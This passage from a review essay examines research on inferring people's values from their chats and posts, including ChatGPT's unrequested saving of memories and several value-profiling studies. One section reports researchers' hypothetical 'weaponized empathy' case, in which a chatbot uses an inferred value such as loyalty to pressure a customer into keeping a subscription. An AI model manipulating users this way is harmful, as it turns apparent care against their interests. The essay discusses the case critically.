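Where the chats offered little evidence, the model sometimes relied on stereotypes. A student who had talked mostly about schoolwork noticed that its predictions about topics he had never raised put technology and mathematics first. The model also got cultural details wrong, such as when it imitated an Italian speaker using a slang phrase she would never use.

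But Gemini could also draw a reasonable conclusion from indirect evidence. One man had never discussed national security directly, but Gemini scored him 5 on it, matching his own answer. It relied on his interest in strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school, and also noted that he had mentioned the horrors of war. He was struck that it had distinguished his concern from "mindless flag-waving".

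### Whether the questionnaire is the right standard

Some participants doubted the accuracy of their questionnaire answers, so differences between those answers and Gemini's inferences may not always be Gemini's errors. Among the five who preferred the inferred chart, one woman realised that she had misread some questions. Another thought that, as a Korean, she had kept too close to the middle of the scale. A participant who chose his own chart still said that his wish to be rich, which he had tried to talk himself out of, "leaks through" in his chats.

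The questions can also mean different things to different people. One woman hesitated over whether she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she thought saying so might make her sound like a Republican. She wanted society to be energetic now so that it would be stable in the long run, a view that no single number from 1 to 6 can express.

Sometimes both scores were defensible. One woman gave herself a 5 for caring for nature, while Gemini gave her a 2. She conceded that she cared a lot but did little about it. Her own score might better predict whether she would support a new nature reserve, while Gemini's might better predict whether she would help plant trees.

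To settle such cases, researchers would need to test which profile better predicts something that neither was based on. For example, Schwartz describes an experiment in which values predicted how people divided money with a partner, so researchers could give participants the same task and compare the two profiles' predictions. Yun and colleagues didn't do this because they were studying how people perceive AI's inferences, and they say they weren't measuring how accurate the AI was.

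### Years of Reddit comments in one profile

Day's transcripts came from one artificial friendship. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues, 2023) used text from many more conversations and tested its profiles against behaviour. If a profile captures what someone cares about, people with different profiles should disagree more often.

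The researchers began with exchanges from five Reddit forums, on Brexit, climate, Black Lives Matter, the Democrats and the Republicans. Crowd workers had already labelled whether each reply agreed with the comment above it. For each user who was still active, the researchers collected up to 1,000 recent comments from anywhere on Reddit. After leaving out those from entertainment and adult forums, they had 11.4 million comments from about 19,000 users, written between 2015 and 2022.

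A BERT classifier then labelled each comment using Schwartz's ten values, and a user's profile was each value's share of that user's labels. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.79 on arguments and short moral scenarios like those it had trained on, but the researchers had no labelled Reddit comments to test it with. Stimulation was one of the two most common values in all five groups, which is odd for people discussing climate or Brexit and may be a sign of errors.

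The labels also recorded only whether a value was relevant to a text. In the training scenarios, the researchers gave the same label to texts that supported a value and texts that went against it. A user who constantly mocked tradition could therefore end up with a profile in which tradition is prominent.

The researchers compared profiles in four ways. One counts the pairs of values that two users rank in opposite orders. Ten values form 45 pairs, and the similarity is

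S = 1 − (2 × number of opposite pairs) / 45

Two users who differ on 15 pairs have a similarity of 0.33. The researchers checked whether users who disagreed had less similar profiles than users who agreed, using 100 combinations of forum, similarity measure and minimum number of labels per user. For each, they calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Most tests favoured no difference, and only six gave a factor above 3 for the expected difference. Five of those six came from the Black Lives Matter forum.

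Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that the link appeared in that forum because its users had the most diverse profiles. But they base this on the forum having the highest average, and by their own formula a higher figure means more similar profiles. Either they mislabelled the figure or the explanation is wrong. In a second experiment, 26 people completed the 21-item PVQ and judged posts themselves, but most results were inconclusive.

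These findings are weak evidence against the profiles, because people can disagree about facts rather than values. The researchers also found pairs of comments in which nobody was reasoning from values. Combining all of a person's comments could also have hidden a real link.

### What a combined profile hides

Suppose a woman writes about politics and about raising children, and a perfect classifier counts two values in her comments:

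| Subject | Self-direction | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 60 | 20 |
| Children | 10 | 40 |
| Combined | 70 | 60 |

Her combined profile puts self-direction first, which is wrong for everything she writes about children. If she posts half as much about politics the next year, the totals become 40 for self-direction and 50 for security, so security moves into first place. She has only written less about politics, but the profile makes it look as if her priorities have changed.

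Suppose a man has the opposite pattern, with 10 and 40 for politics and 60 and 20 for children. His combined profile is identical to hers, so a similarity measure would predict that they get along, even though they could clash in every discussion of either subject.

Combining text provides a larger sample, which reduces the effect of random errors. It also resembles Schwartz's advice to gather opinions across many subjects, but he recommended looking for what stays constant, and a combined score can be calculated even if nothing does. Both research teams could have checked for consistency by building separate profiles. Van der Meer and colleagues knew which forum each comment came from, and Yun and colleagues had sorted topics into six areas of life before asking Gemini for a single set of answers. Each score would have been based on less text, but the separate profiles could have shown whether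 a single profile was justified. *Value Faces* builds separate profiles for different relationships.

### Weaponized empathy

Yun and colleagues warn that a chatbot could use what it infers about people's values against them. They call this "weaponized empathy", where the system sounds caring and understanding but is meant to steer people or get information out of them. For example, a company's chatbot might correctly infer that a customer prizes loyalty, then tell her that cancelling her subscription would let the team down, to get her to keep it against her own interests.

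People manipulate one another too, but the researchers argue that we have some experience of judging human motives, such as money or status, and can look for signs of deception in a person's face or voice. A chatbot's users see only text and can't inspect the goals its developers trained into it. The chatbot also has no friendship or reputation to lose by manipulating them.

The study didn't test whether Day could manipulate anybody, so this argument is about what could happen. The value profiles were only modestly accurate, which suggests that attempts to target people by their values would often fail. But a manipulator may not need a good profile when people have already told a chatbot what they fear. Participants were more worried about who would use the technology than about the analysis itself. Fourteen weren't uneasy about seeing AI analyse their conversations, while 17 were concerned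 about companies creating value profiles.

The researchers recommend that chatbots keep emotional support separate from suggestions and let users see the reasoning behind an inference. Seeing the reasoning only partly protects users, as the man who gave up his view on national security showed. The researchers therefore also want explanations to include reasons against an inference, and they want chatbots to ask for the user's own view first. Neither measure helps people who never used the chatbot. One participant talked about her mother's politics and another about his roommate's habits, so a system could profile the mother and the roommate without their consent.

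### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Commercial chatbots already save information about their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's memory, a feature that saves details for use in later conversations. Eighty participants, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. The data contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the participants.

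Users had asked for only 84 of these, and ChatGPT had saved the other 96 per cent without a request. To find requests, the researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" and "store", so they could have missed requests in other words or languages. Any missed requests probably made little difference. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. Among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, they still found that ChatGPT had saved more than 95 per cent of memories without a request.

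OpenAI told users in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, but that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless a user asked. Even so, 35 per cent of the users with saved memories had health information in those memories.

About half of the memories (52 per cent) had psychological content. Nearly three-quarters of these concerned desires, a category that includes everyday preferences as well as life goals, and only 11 per cent concerned beliefs, the category in which the researchers placed values. The average user with any memories had about 32 short notes, such as one about feeling lonely at times and wanting more companionship. *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) therefore somewhat overstates this evidence in its headline.

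Most of the memories were faithful to what users had written. GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77 per cent of them directly or in other words, that another 14 per cent followed logically, and that 9 per cent had weak support or none. The study's main figure is less informative. Dash and colleagues describe 84 per cent of memories as directly grounded in what users said, but they report measuring the share of a memory's words that appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. An inaccurate memory that reused words from that history could therefore score well.

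When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". The user may well have liked the band, but could also have been choosing music for a friend's party. The note leaves out the request, which would have let a reader consider both explanations. Zaman and Hoque found a more serious version of this problem in health conversations, where ChatGPT sometimes turned a passing symptom into a lasting diagnosis. It could similarly record someone's priorities during a bad week as permanent.

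### What OpenAI has changed

The saved memories in both studies came from an older design. OpenAI says ChatGPT originally wrote memories only during a conversation. In April 2025, the company added a background process called "dreaming" that draws on a user's past chats. In June 2026, it announced a more capable version in *Dreaming*, partly to deal with outdated and incorrect memories. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that paying users in the United States got it first, with free users to follow.

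Users now have more control over what ChatGPT remembers. It writes a summary of the information it has stored about them, which they can read and correct, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. They can also see which stored information it used to personalise an answer, and edit or delete it. But the system relies even less than before on explicit requests to remember something, because it combines information from many conversations in the background. Users can easily correct a false statement about their job, but it is harder to notice that a summary has merged what they want at work with what they want at home. Zaman and Hoque's data end in February 2026 and Dash and colleagues' study is older, so neither shows how accurate the new summaries are.

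## Comparing one person's values across relationships

Building a separate profile for each relationship is one way to avoid mixing up what someone wants at work with what they want at home. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh) did this using 79 existing chat logs from WhatsApp, iMessage, Discord and Slack. The 18 participants uploaded between three and seven logs each, and each log covered one person or group, such as a boss, a mother or a gaming group.

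Each profile shows demonstrated values, meaning the values a person expresses within one relationship. The researchers don't treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others, or as an estimate of the person's underlying values. For example, someone can care a great deal about achievement but never show it to their grandmother.

### From a chat log to ten ratings

The program sorts the messages in a log by time and starts a new conversation after every gap of more than two hours. In pilot tests, thresholds under one hour often cut a discussion in two, while thresholds over four hours joined unrelated ones. The exact threshold makes little difference to the final profile. When the researchers divided three logs again using thresholds from one to eight hours, the new profiles correlated with the two-hour ones at 0.996 or more.

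A language model, Gemma 3 27B, then rates each conversation for Schwartz's ten values. It reads everyone's messages, with the names replaced, but rates only the participant. Ratings run from 1, if the participant acts against the value, to 5, if they strongly demonstrate it. If the conversation contains no evidence either way, the model should answer "no data". The researchers ran the model on servers that their university controlled, so that no private messages went to a commercial AI company.

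Confusing a 1 with "no data" can create false differences between relationships. Suppose a woman talks about safety in five of ten conversations with her sister, and each of the five gets a 4 for security. If the other five count as "no data", her average is 4. If the model wrongly gives two of them a 1, her average falls to 3.1. She then seems to care less about security with her sister than with a friend who brings the subject up every time.

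Gemma often made this mistake. On 245 of the researchers' own conversations, 38 per cent of its ratings were 1s, compared with 3.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 found no data in more than two-thirds of the cases that Gemma rated 1. A clearer prompt reduced Gemma's share of 1s to 20 per cent. The researchers think some of the remaining 1s are defensible, such as a low rating for conformity when someone decides to put off work.

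### Giving revealing conversations more weight

To limit the effect of ratings with little evidence behind them, the program uses a weighted average. The model gives each conversation an insight score from 0 to 100 for how much it reveals about the participant's values. It also gives each rating a confidence score from 0 to 100 for how much evidence supports it. The weight of a rating is

w = [(1 − α) + α × insight/100] × confidence/100

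with α = 0.8. The part in square brackets runs from 0.2 to 1, so the most revealing conversation counts five times as much as the least revealing one when confidence is equal. The researchers settled on 0.8 because people in the pilot found that lower values gave profiles less like their own view of each relationship.

Suppose a man has two conversations with his boss that get a rating for achievement:

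| Conversation | Rating | Insight | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His career plans | 5 | 100 | 90 | (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.0) × 0.9 = 0.90 |
| Booking a meeting room | 2 | 10 | 50 | (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.14 |

His score for achievement with his boss is (0.90 × 5 + 0.14 × 2) / (0.90 + 0.14), or about 4.6. A plain average would be 3.5.

This makes sense if the second exchange provides little information about him. But a revealing conversation isn't always typical. If he talks about his ambitions once and gets out of extra work in six short exchanges like the second, the conversation about ambition still outweighs the six exchanges combined (0.90 against 0.84). His profile would then describe how he talks about achievement better than it describes how he usually behaves.

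### Telling relationships apart

The researchers first tested whether a person's profiles differ enough to tell their relationships apart. For each relationship, they averaged the ratings from 70 per cent of the conversations. A program then assigned each of some remaining conversations to the relationship whose average it resembled most. The program was right 36.8 per cent of the time, against 23.0 per cent for random guessing, and it beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants.

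The ratings differ between relationships, but this may be because of the topic of conversation rather than the other person. One participant scored high on achievement in a Discord group for speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible. He would probably have scored high with anyone he discussed speedrunning with.

The way the researchers divided the data may also have made the task easier. If he discussed one attempt on Monday and came back to it on Tuesday, the first conversation could have gone into the average and the second into the test. A stricter design would average older conversations and test on much later ones. To separate the effect of the relationship from that of the subject, the researchers would have to compare conversations about the same subject with different people.

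### What participants said about themselves

In the second test, participants rated their agreement with up to ten statements before they saw their profiles, for example that they show more achievement towards their advisor than towards their friends. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the program about the direction of the difference in 71.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also tended to agree more strongly when the inferred difference was larger.

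These were probably the easiest questions to get right, because the program picked each person's largest statistically significant differences. Some may still have been due to chance. Someone with four logs has six pairs of relationships and ten values, which makes 60 possible comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three would look significant even if nothing differed. The researchers reasonably avoided small differences because people may not notice them in themselves, but this means the 71.2 per cent doesn't apply to every difference a user might see.

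Participants may also have relied on common knowledge. Most people would guess that a student shows achievement values more strongly with an advisor than with friends, and Gemma could infer the same from messages about deadlines. If strangers who knew only the words "advisor" and "friends" matched the program 65 per cent of the time, the 71.2 per cent would be weak evidence about the individual. The researchers didn't make this comparison.

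### Whether the ratings follow Schwartz's circle

In the third test, the researchers checked whether values that are close on Schwartz's circle also went together in the 5,869 rated conversations. These are the average correlations, adjusted for each participant's general level:

| Distance on the circle | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.10 |
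| 5 (opposites) | −0.17 |

The steady decline suggests the ratings aren't arbitrary. But the prompt set Gemma up as an assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory, and Gemma's training data very likely included descriptions of the circle. Some of the pattern may therefore come from that training rather than from the messages.

Gemma also seems to have inferred values from small talk that gave no evidence of them. It rated self-direction, stimulation and conformity in more than 94 per cent of conversations, and it is hard to believe that nearly every chat contains evidence about conformity. It rated tradition in only 18 per cent and universalism in 21 per cent, so the profiles are less reliable for those two.

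### No human check, and a narrow sample

No annotators checked Gemma's labels because the researchers didn't want to show private messages to strangers, who would also have missed much of the meaning. One participant's chat looked threatening and religious because of an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. Gemma took another participant's joke with his mother literally and gave him a low universalism rating. The researchers could have asked participants to rate a few of their own conversations before seeing Gemma's ratings, which would have kept the messages private.

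Comparing models gives some idea of the error. Twelve language models rated the 245 conversations from the researchers' own chats, and pairs of models differed by an average of 0.84 points on the five-point scale. The models agreed better on the average profile for a whole log, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A profile is therefore more trustworthy than the rating of any one conversation, though models can share mistakes.

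Some participants changed their minds when they read the evidence. One had seen that some results were the opposite of his own answers, but after looking at the conversations he said, "I can't dispute any of the logic". He may have learned something about himself, or he may have deferred to the machine's results because they were well explained, as some people did in the study with the chatbot Day.

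The participants were mostly students or graduates, with a median age of 19.5, and the researchers recruited them through personal networks, university mailing lists and messaging groups. Participants chose which chats to upload, and people in the pilot said they had held back sensitive ones. For some relationships, the important conversations weren't in the logs, as with one man who texted his friends but phoned his father about anything serious.

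### Security in two work relationships

One participant compared her security scores in two work relationships. One score was low, and she at first wondered whether something had changed between her and the other person. Then she opened the conversations and saw that the security label came from her cautious wording in one relationship, when she asked for permission to launch a study, and from her worries about the project's data privacy and ethical risks in the other.

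The difference between the scores can't show that she ranks security higher in one relationship. She may be equally careful in both, thinking of her own position in one and other people's data in the other. Both concerns fit Schwartz's broad definition of security.

Other participants' profiles differed for other reasons. The speedrunner's group constantly gave him opportunities to talk about achievement. Another man seldom talked about achievement in his chats but said he valued it much more than they suggested.

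The closest example to a change in ranking is a student who uploaded chats from two group projects, one that he led and one in which he was an ordinary member. He scored higher on power and lower on benevolence as leader than as a member, and he attributed the difference to what each role required of him. In both groups he may have wanted a finished project that everyone was happy with, and pursued it by giving instructions as leader and offering help as a member.

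### Changing priorities or changing expression

*Value Faces* is good evidence that the values people express vary between relationships, but weak evidence that their priorities change. The model rates each value separately, so a higher score for achievement in one relationship doesn't mean that the person ranks it above another value there. To show that two values switched priority, a study would need to compare situations from both relationships in which those values conflict and the stakes are similar.

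Koo and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which a woman argues for her own judgment with a colleague but defers to her mother on the same question. She seems to put self-direction above conformity with the colleague and below it with her mother. But she may agree with her mother only to avoid an argument and then do what she had already planned, so her later actions would be better evidence of her values than her messages.

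Other researchers have asked people directly how much a value matters to them in each part of life, so the results don't depend on what people happened to write in a message. In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) asked adolescents from six groups in Israel and Germany to rate values separately for their family, their school and their country. In *Value differentiation in adolescence* (2012), 3,497 adolescents rated values for the same three contexts, and some adolescents' ratings differed more between contexts than others' did. A single profile may therefore describe some people well and others badly.

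Like Rahman and colleagues, some psychologists separate a person's general priorities from those of the moment. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) calls a value's general importance to a person a "value trait" and its importance during a single act a "value state".

To measure value states, Skimina and colleagues prompted 374 people in Poland seven times a day for a week. Participants wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and rated how important nine values had been to them while they did it. Of the activities for which avoiding danger was especially important, 21 per cent were journeys by car, bus, train or plane, more than any other kind. A journey involves enough danger to make safety matter more for a while, even if the person's general view of safety stays the same.

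### Person, situation and error

Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in people's scores is stable. The usual model treats each score as a sum:

score = the person's stable level + a shift for the situation + error

Suppose a program rates security in eight conversations, two for each of these relationships:

| | With the boss | With a friend | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 3.5 |
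| Man | 2 and 1 | 4 and 3 | 2.5 |

The overall average is 3, and the variance (the average squared distance from it) is 1.5. This total has three parts:

- The two people's averages are each 0.5 from the overall average, which contributes 0.5² = 0.25.
- The average for each relationship is 1 point from that person's own average, which contributes 1² = 1.
- Each conversation is 0.5 from the average for its relationship, which contributes another 0.25.

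In this simple calculation, stable differences between the two people account for a sixth of the variance, the situation for two-thirds and error for a sixth. With only one conversation per relationship, nobody could separate the effect of the situation from error. If the woman's only score with her boss were a 5, it might reflect how she behaves with him or a mistake by the program.

### "State Beats Trait"

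Harry, Ngong and colleagues applied this model to language in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (January 2026). For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they took three posts from three different forums. Two programs extracted features such as emotional words from every post, and GPT-4o used these features to answer questionnaires as if it were the post's author. The questionnaires covered 26 scales, including Schwartz's ten values.

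The researchers found that 72 to 74 per cent of the variation was within people and 26 to 28 per cent was between them (27.6 per cent for security). Their subtitle, "State Beats Trait", summarises this result, with "trait" meaning the stable part of the variation and "state" the passing part.

But their figure for the state includes all the error, because each user had only one post per forum and the researchers couldn't separate the two. They argue that noise alone wouldn't produce sensible patterns, such as higher security scores on a personal finance forum. These patterns suggest that some of the variation is real, but not how much. The error was probably large, because the two programs' scores for the same scale and the same posts correlated at only 0.06 on average, far less than they would have if both had measured the author's state accurately.

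The stable share is also doubtful. If every score were random, with a variance of 1, the averages of three scores would still differ from person to person, with a variance of 1/3. Treating this variance as a stable difference between people would give a stable share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 per cent, close to the reported 26 per cent. Harry and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their figure a likely upper bound.

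Harry and Feng (2026) later corrected for this in *Personas Are Not People*. Using the same Reddit users, they found that stable differences made up only about 1 per cent of the variation in five personality traits, but they did not report a result for values. A similar correction would cut the 27.6 per cent for security to about 5 per cent.

People can still have stable values despite such a low figure, because it describes single posts. Suppose 5 per cent of the variation between posts is stable and 95 per cent changes independently from one post to the next. If researchers average 100 posts per person, the changing part shrinks from 95 to 0.95, while the stable part stays at 5. Stable differences make up 5 / 5.95, or 84 per cent, of the variation between people's averages. A profile drawn from many posts can therefore be fairly stable even though each post reveals almost nothing. The posts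 would have to cover many subjects, since 100 posts about one hurricane don't vary independently.

A stable average is still a poor guide to how someone will behave in a particular situation, and a language model may rely on it too much. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the Reddit users from a fixed description of each. The simulated people behaved almost the same everywhere. Differences between people accounted for 91 per cent of the variation, or 80 per cent when the prompt also named the forum. The figure for the real users was 1 per cent, though this exaggerates the contrast because scores taken from single posts contain so much error. Still, an AI system that has only one profile of a user could easily expect that person to be more consistent than they are.

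The chat logs from *Value Faces* would suit this analysis better than the Reddit posts because they contain an average of 74 conversations per relationship. Researchers could use them to separate a person's stable level of a value from the shift in each relationship and from error. The shift would still combine the effects of the other person, the usual subjects and the participant's role.

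## Questionnaire profiles against rankings made in concrete situations

Unlike the participants in *Value Faces*, those in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) ranked their values directly. People in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a Schwartz questionnaire, then ranked the values behind their answers to specific questions, such as whether a person should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight. The researchers made the dataset, Re3Culture, to help developers adapt AI models to particular cultures, but it can also show how well a general profile predicts situated priorities, meaning the ranking a person gives for one concrete situation.

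The researchers report more than 700 participants in their summary, but their tables list 924, all of whom completed the questionnaire. Judging by the averages in those tables, only about 500 also answered the situated questions. They gave 6,402 answers to 4,219 different questions.

### How participants ranked their values

The researchers collected candidate questions from real conversations with chatbots and from earlier datasets, and had models write more. GPT-5.2 kept the questions whose answers depend on values and not only on facts, then searched the web for evidence that people face or discuss such situations. Several models answered each question, both in their default manner and while role-playing members of different cultures. A question stayed in the set only if the answers showed several defensible orders of priority and the answers for the target culture differed from those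 for other cultures. Finally, the researchers dropped questions where changing the priorities wouldn't change the advice.

Participants filled in the 21-item PVQ, chose a topic such as family or work, and picked a question. They rated how important the question was in their culture, how differently other cultures would answer it, and how realistic it was. If any rating was below 4 out of 5, they had to pick another question.

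The program then showed participants up to about 12 values that might bear on the question, which models had also supplied. The researchers had grouped 544,447 short statements from the models' answers into 396 values in everyday language, such as "being honest while staying tactful". Participants chose the values that mattered to the question, added any that were missing, ranked them, and wrote an answer that followed the ranking. They did this twice, first as they thought their community would and then for themselves.

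On the question about the spotlight, one participant in Singapore thought the community would rank modesty first, followed by rewarding competence and then social harmony. The participant's own ranking began with rewarding competence, followed by personal growth and being genuine. Yet the participant's own answer and the one they expected from the community were both against staying in the background.

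### What 53 per cent means

To compare these rankings with the questionnaire, the researchers had GPT-5.4 assign each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten. The top value got a strength of 2 and the others a strength of 1. For every pair of Schwartz values with unequal strengths, the researchers checked whether the person's PVQ scores put the two in the same order.

Here is an invented example, using values from the researchers' list. A woman considers whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill:

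| Her ranking | Schwartz value | Strength | Her PVQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fulfilling responsibility to care for dependents | Benevolence | 2 | 5.0 |
| 2. Making your own major life choices | Self-direction | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3. Ensuring long-term financial security | Security | 1 | 4.5 |

Two of the three pairs count. Her PVQ scores correctly put benevolence above security but wrongly put self-direction above benevolence, so the accuracy is 50 per cent. The third pair doesn't count because self-direction and security both have a strength of 1, even though she ranked self-direction higher. The researchers would also have left out the pair of benevolence and self-direction if her PVQ scores for them had been equal.

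In the real data, people's own PVQ profiles gave the right order for about 53 per cent of pairs, while guessing would give 50 per cent. This is a rank correlation of about 0.06 (the 53 per cent in the right order minus the 47 per cent in the wrong one). Profiles borrowed from participants with very different questionnaire answers did worse, so the questionnaire contains some information about people's priorities in concrete situations, but for any single decision it is hardly better than guessing.

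### How much of this is measurement error

The scoring may have hidden a stronger link, because it compares only the values that a person chose for a question. If someone's questionnaire ranks power last and they never choose power, the questionnaire has predicted their choices correctly, but this is not counted in the 53 per cent. The remaining comparisons are between values the person thought important enough to choose, which probably have similar questionnaire scores. Participants also chose fewer than three values per question on average, which left little to compare.

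The mapping could also introduce errors. GPT-5.4 had to put each value into a single category even if it fitted several. "Maintaining social harmony and stability" could be conformity or security, and it was the most common of the 396 values in the model answers used to make the list. If GPT-5.4 chose the wrong category for it, the mistake would affect everyone who picked that value and wouldn't average out. The researchers don't report having people check the mapping.

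The questionnaire was also short, with 21 items for ten values. Most scores are based on two answers, so they move in half-point steps and often tie. The European Social Survey has since revised the scale to 20 shorter, simpler items, according to *Revision and cross-cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale for self-completion modes* (2025). Some Schwartz questionnaires also do not clearly separate certain values, including three pairs that Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues discuss in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' portrait value questionnaire items*. A half-point difference between two such values is therefore weak evidence of which one a person puts first.

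A rough calculation shows how much these errors could matter. The models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested on Russian texts picked the right one of ten values 68 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.4 did no better, both labels in a pair would be right in 0.68 × 0.68, or 46 per cent of comparisons. Suppose the questionnaire was right half the time on the rest. An overall accuracy of 53 per cent would then mean that it was right for about 56 per cent of the correctly labelled pairs. If the short questionnaire also reversed a quarter of people's true general priorities, an error-free one would have been right for about 63 per cent of those pairs. This estimate is probably too high, since GPT-5.4 is a newer model and had definitions of the ten values, which probably made its labels more accurate. Measurement error could therefore explain a good part of the poor result, but under these assumptions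 an error-free questionnaire would still be wrong for more than a third of the correctly labelled pairs.

The choice of questions also made it less likely that the questionnaire profiles would match participants' rankings. The filtering removed questions with one obvious order of priorities. Participants then looked for questions on which their culture stands out, but they may not differ from their neighbours on those questions. They also gave the community's ranking just before their own. Reviewers sent work back if a participant's two sets of answers were too similar in more than 80 per cent of cases, so someone who simply agreed with their community may have felt pressure to invent a difference. Still, a profile would be most useful in difficult conflicts, because nobody needs one when the answer is obvious.

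The study's main omission is a measure of how consistently people rank the same values. If participants had repeated their rankings for the same questions a month later and matched their first rankings for only 60 per cent of pairs, 53 per cent would look respectable. A 90 per cent match would clearly show that the questionnaire was missing something stable in their rankings.

### Conformity in law, self-direction in life choices

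The researchers also compared topics. They turned each person's strengths into shares that add up to 1, so the woman in the example would have 0.5 for benevolence and 0.25 each for self-direction and security. These are the average shares of two values across the four cultures:

| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Personal life choices and direction | 0.115 | 0.361 |

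Conformity ranks above the other value on legal questions but far below it on questions about how to live, so no single ranking of the two fits both topics.

But these are averages, so they don't show that any one person reversed their order of values. Participants chose their own topics, and the people who picked legal questions may have differed from those who picked life choices. The lists of values also depended on the question. The list for a legal question is likely to include "following laws and established rules", while the list for a career question is likely to include "making your own major life choices". Each value may have applied to one topic and hardly at all to the other.

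A questionnaire could also still be useful if a topic shifted everyone's values. Suppose legal questions move everyone toward conformity by the same amount. On these questions, Anna, who cares a lot about self-direction, gives it a share of 0.2 and conformity 0.3. Ben, who cares less about it, gives self-direction 0.05 and conformity 0.4. Anna's questionnaire ranks self-direction above conformity, which is the wrong order for legal questions. But it correctly implies that she will give self-direction a larger share than Ben does, on legal questions as well as on careers. The accuracy test measures only the order of values within one person, so it can't detect whether the questionnaire compares people correctly. Someone could test this by checking, topic by topic, whether people with high PVQ scores for self-direction choose it more often than others do.

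### What a preference or an answer leaves out

People usually tell AI developers what they want by picking the better of two answers from a model, which takes less effort than ranking values. To find out whether such choices reveal values, Yao and colleagues used PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries talked to chatbots, rated the answers and commented on their ratings. They took conversations about values or controversial subjects from 200 of these people and had a model classify the reasons in the comments.

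People said they preferred an answer because it matched their values in only 11.4 per cent of the comments. They mentioned helpfulness in 55.7 per cent and factual accuracy in 29.5 per cent. Even in the quarter of cases where the two answers differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4 per cent of the comments mentioned values. These figures probably understate the influence of values, because someone who called an answer about abortion "helpful" may have meant that it took their side. Still, the low figures show that a developer can't assume a preference is about values.

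As Machidon and colleagues found with moral verdicts, people can give the same answer for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned about whether information is accurate and can be checked, and the second about public safety and social order. This example doesn't show how often that happens.

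Readers usually can't tell how someone ranks their values from a written answer, even a full one. A model judged that 95.3 per cent of participants' answers fitted the values they had chosen, but that only 34.9 per cent clearly reflected the ranking. When the researchers secretly swapped the top two values, 84.5 per cent of the answers still fitted. The 95.3 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because participants were told to follow their rankings and reviewers returned answers that didn't.

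Two people's rankings were most alike when they came from the same culture and answered questions on the same topic. Rankings differed more between cultures, and between topics within one culture. The researchers conclude that a ranking might be reusable for related questions. This is plausible, but some of the similarity may come from the lists of values that participants ranked. Lists for questions on the same topic tend to contain similar values, and the longer lists reserved up to three places for values that a model had named while playing a member of the participant's culture.

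Culture is also not a good substitute for knowing the individual. In the questionnaire scores, groups within a culture that differed in age, gender, region or ethnicity were on average 0.306 points apart, almost as far apart as the cultures were (0.354).

### Advice that follows a questionnaire profile

The main argument for general profiles is that a ranking made for one question is of little help with a question about something else. People ask chatbots for advice about situations for which they have never ranked their values. If Schwartz is right that values hold across situations, one questionnaire could guide the advice in all of them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) bases a method on this argument.

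Poole and Jahanbakhsh started with 959 Americans who had completed the 57-item PVQ and selected 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible. They also had a model write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two of Schwartz's 19 values conflict.

The method doesn't apply the whole profile to every question. A model first rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this by the person's PVQ score, measured from that person's own average, and picks the two values with the highest products. Suppose a man asks whether to leave a steady job and start a business:

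| Value | His score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Caring | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Nature | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The program tells the model to favour personal security and caring and to give less weight to achievement. Nature is his strongest value, but it is not relevant to the question.

The researchers tried this instruction alone and together with two stronger interventions. In activation steering, they added numbers to the model's internal activations while it wrote, to push it toward the chosen values. In the other, they trained a small add-on for each value, using pairs of responses of which only one expressed that value. Another model then rated the values in each response. The table shows how well these ratings matched the person's profile, counting only the values relevant to the scenario, and how a model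 judged the logic of the advice on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the model received | Rank correlation | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The selected values and trained add-ons | 0.522 | 3.41 |

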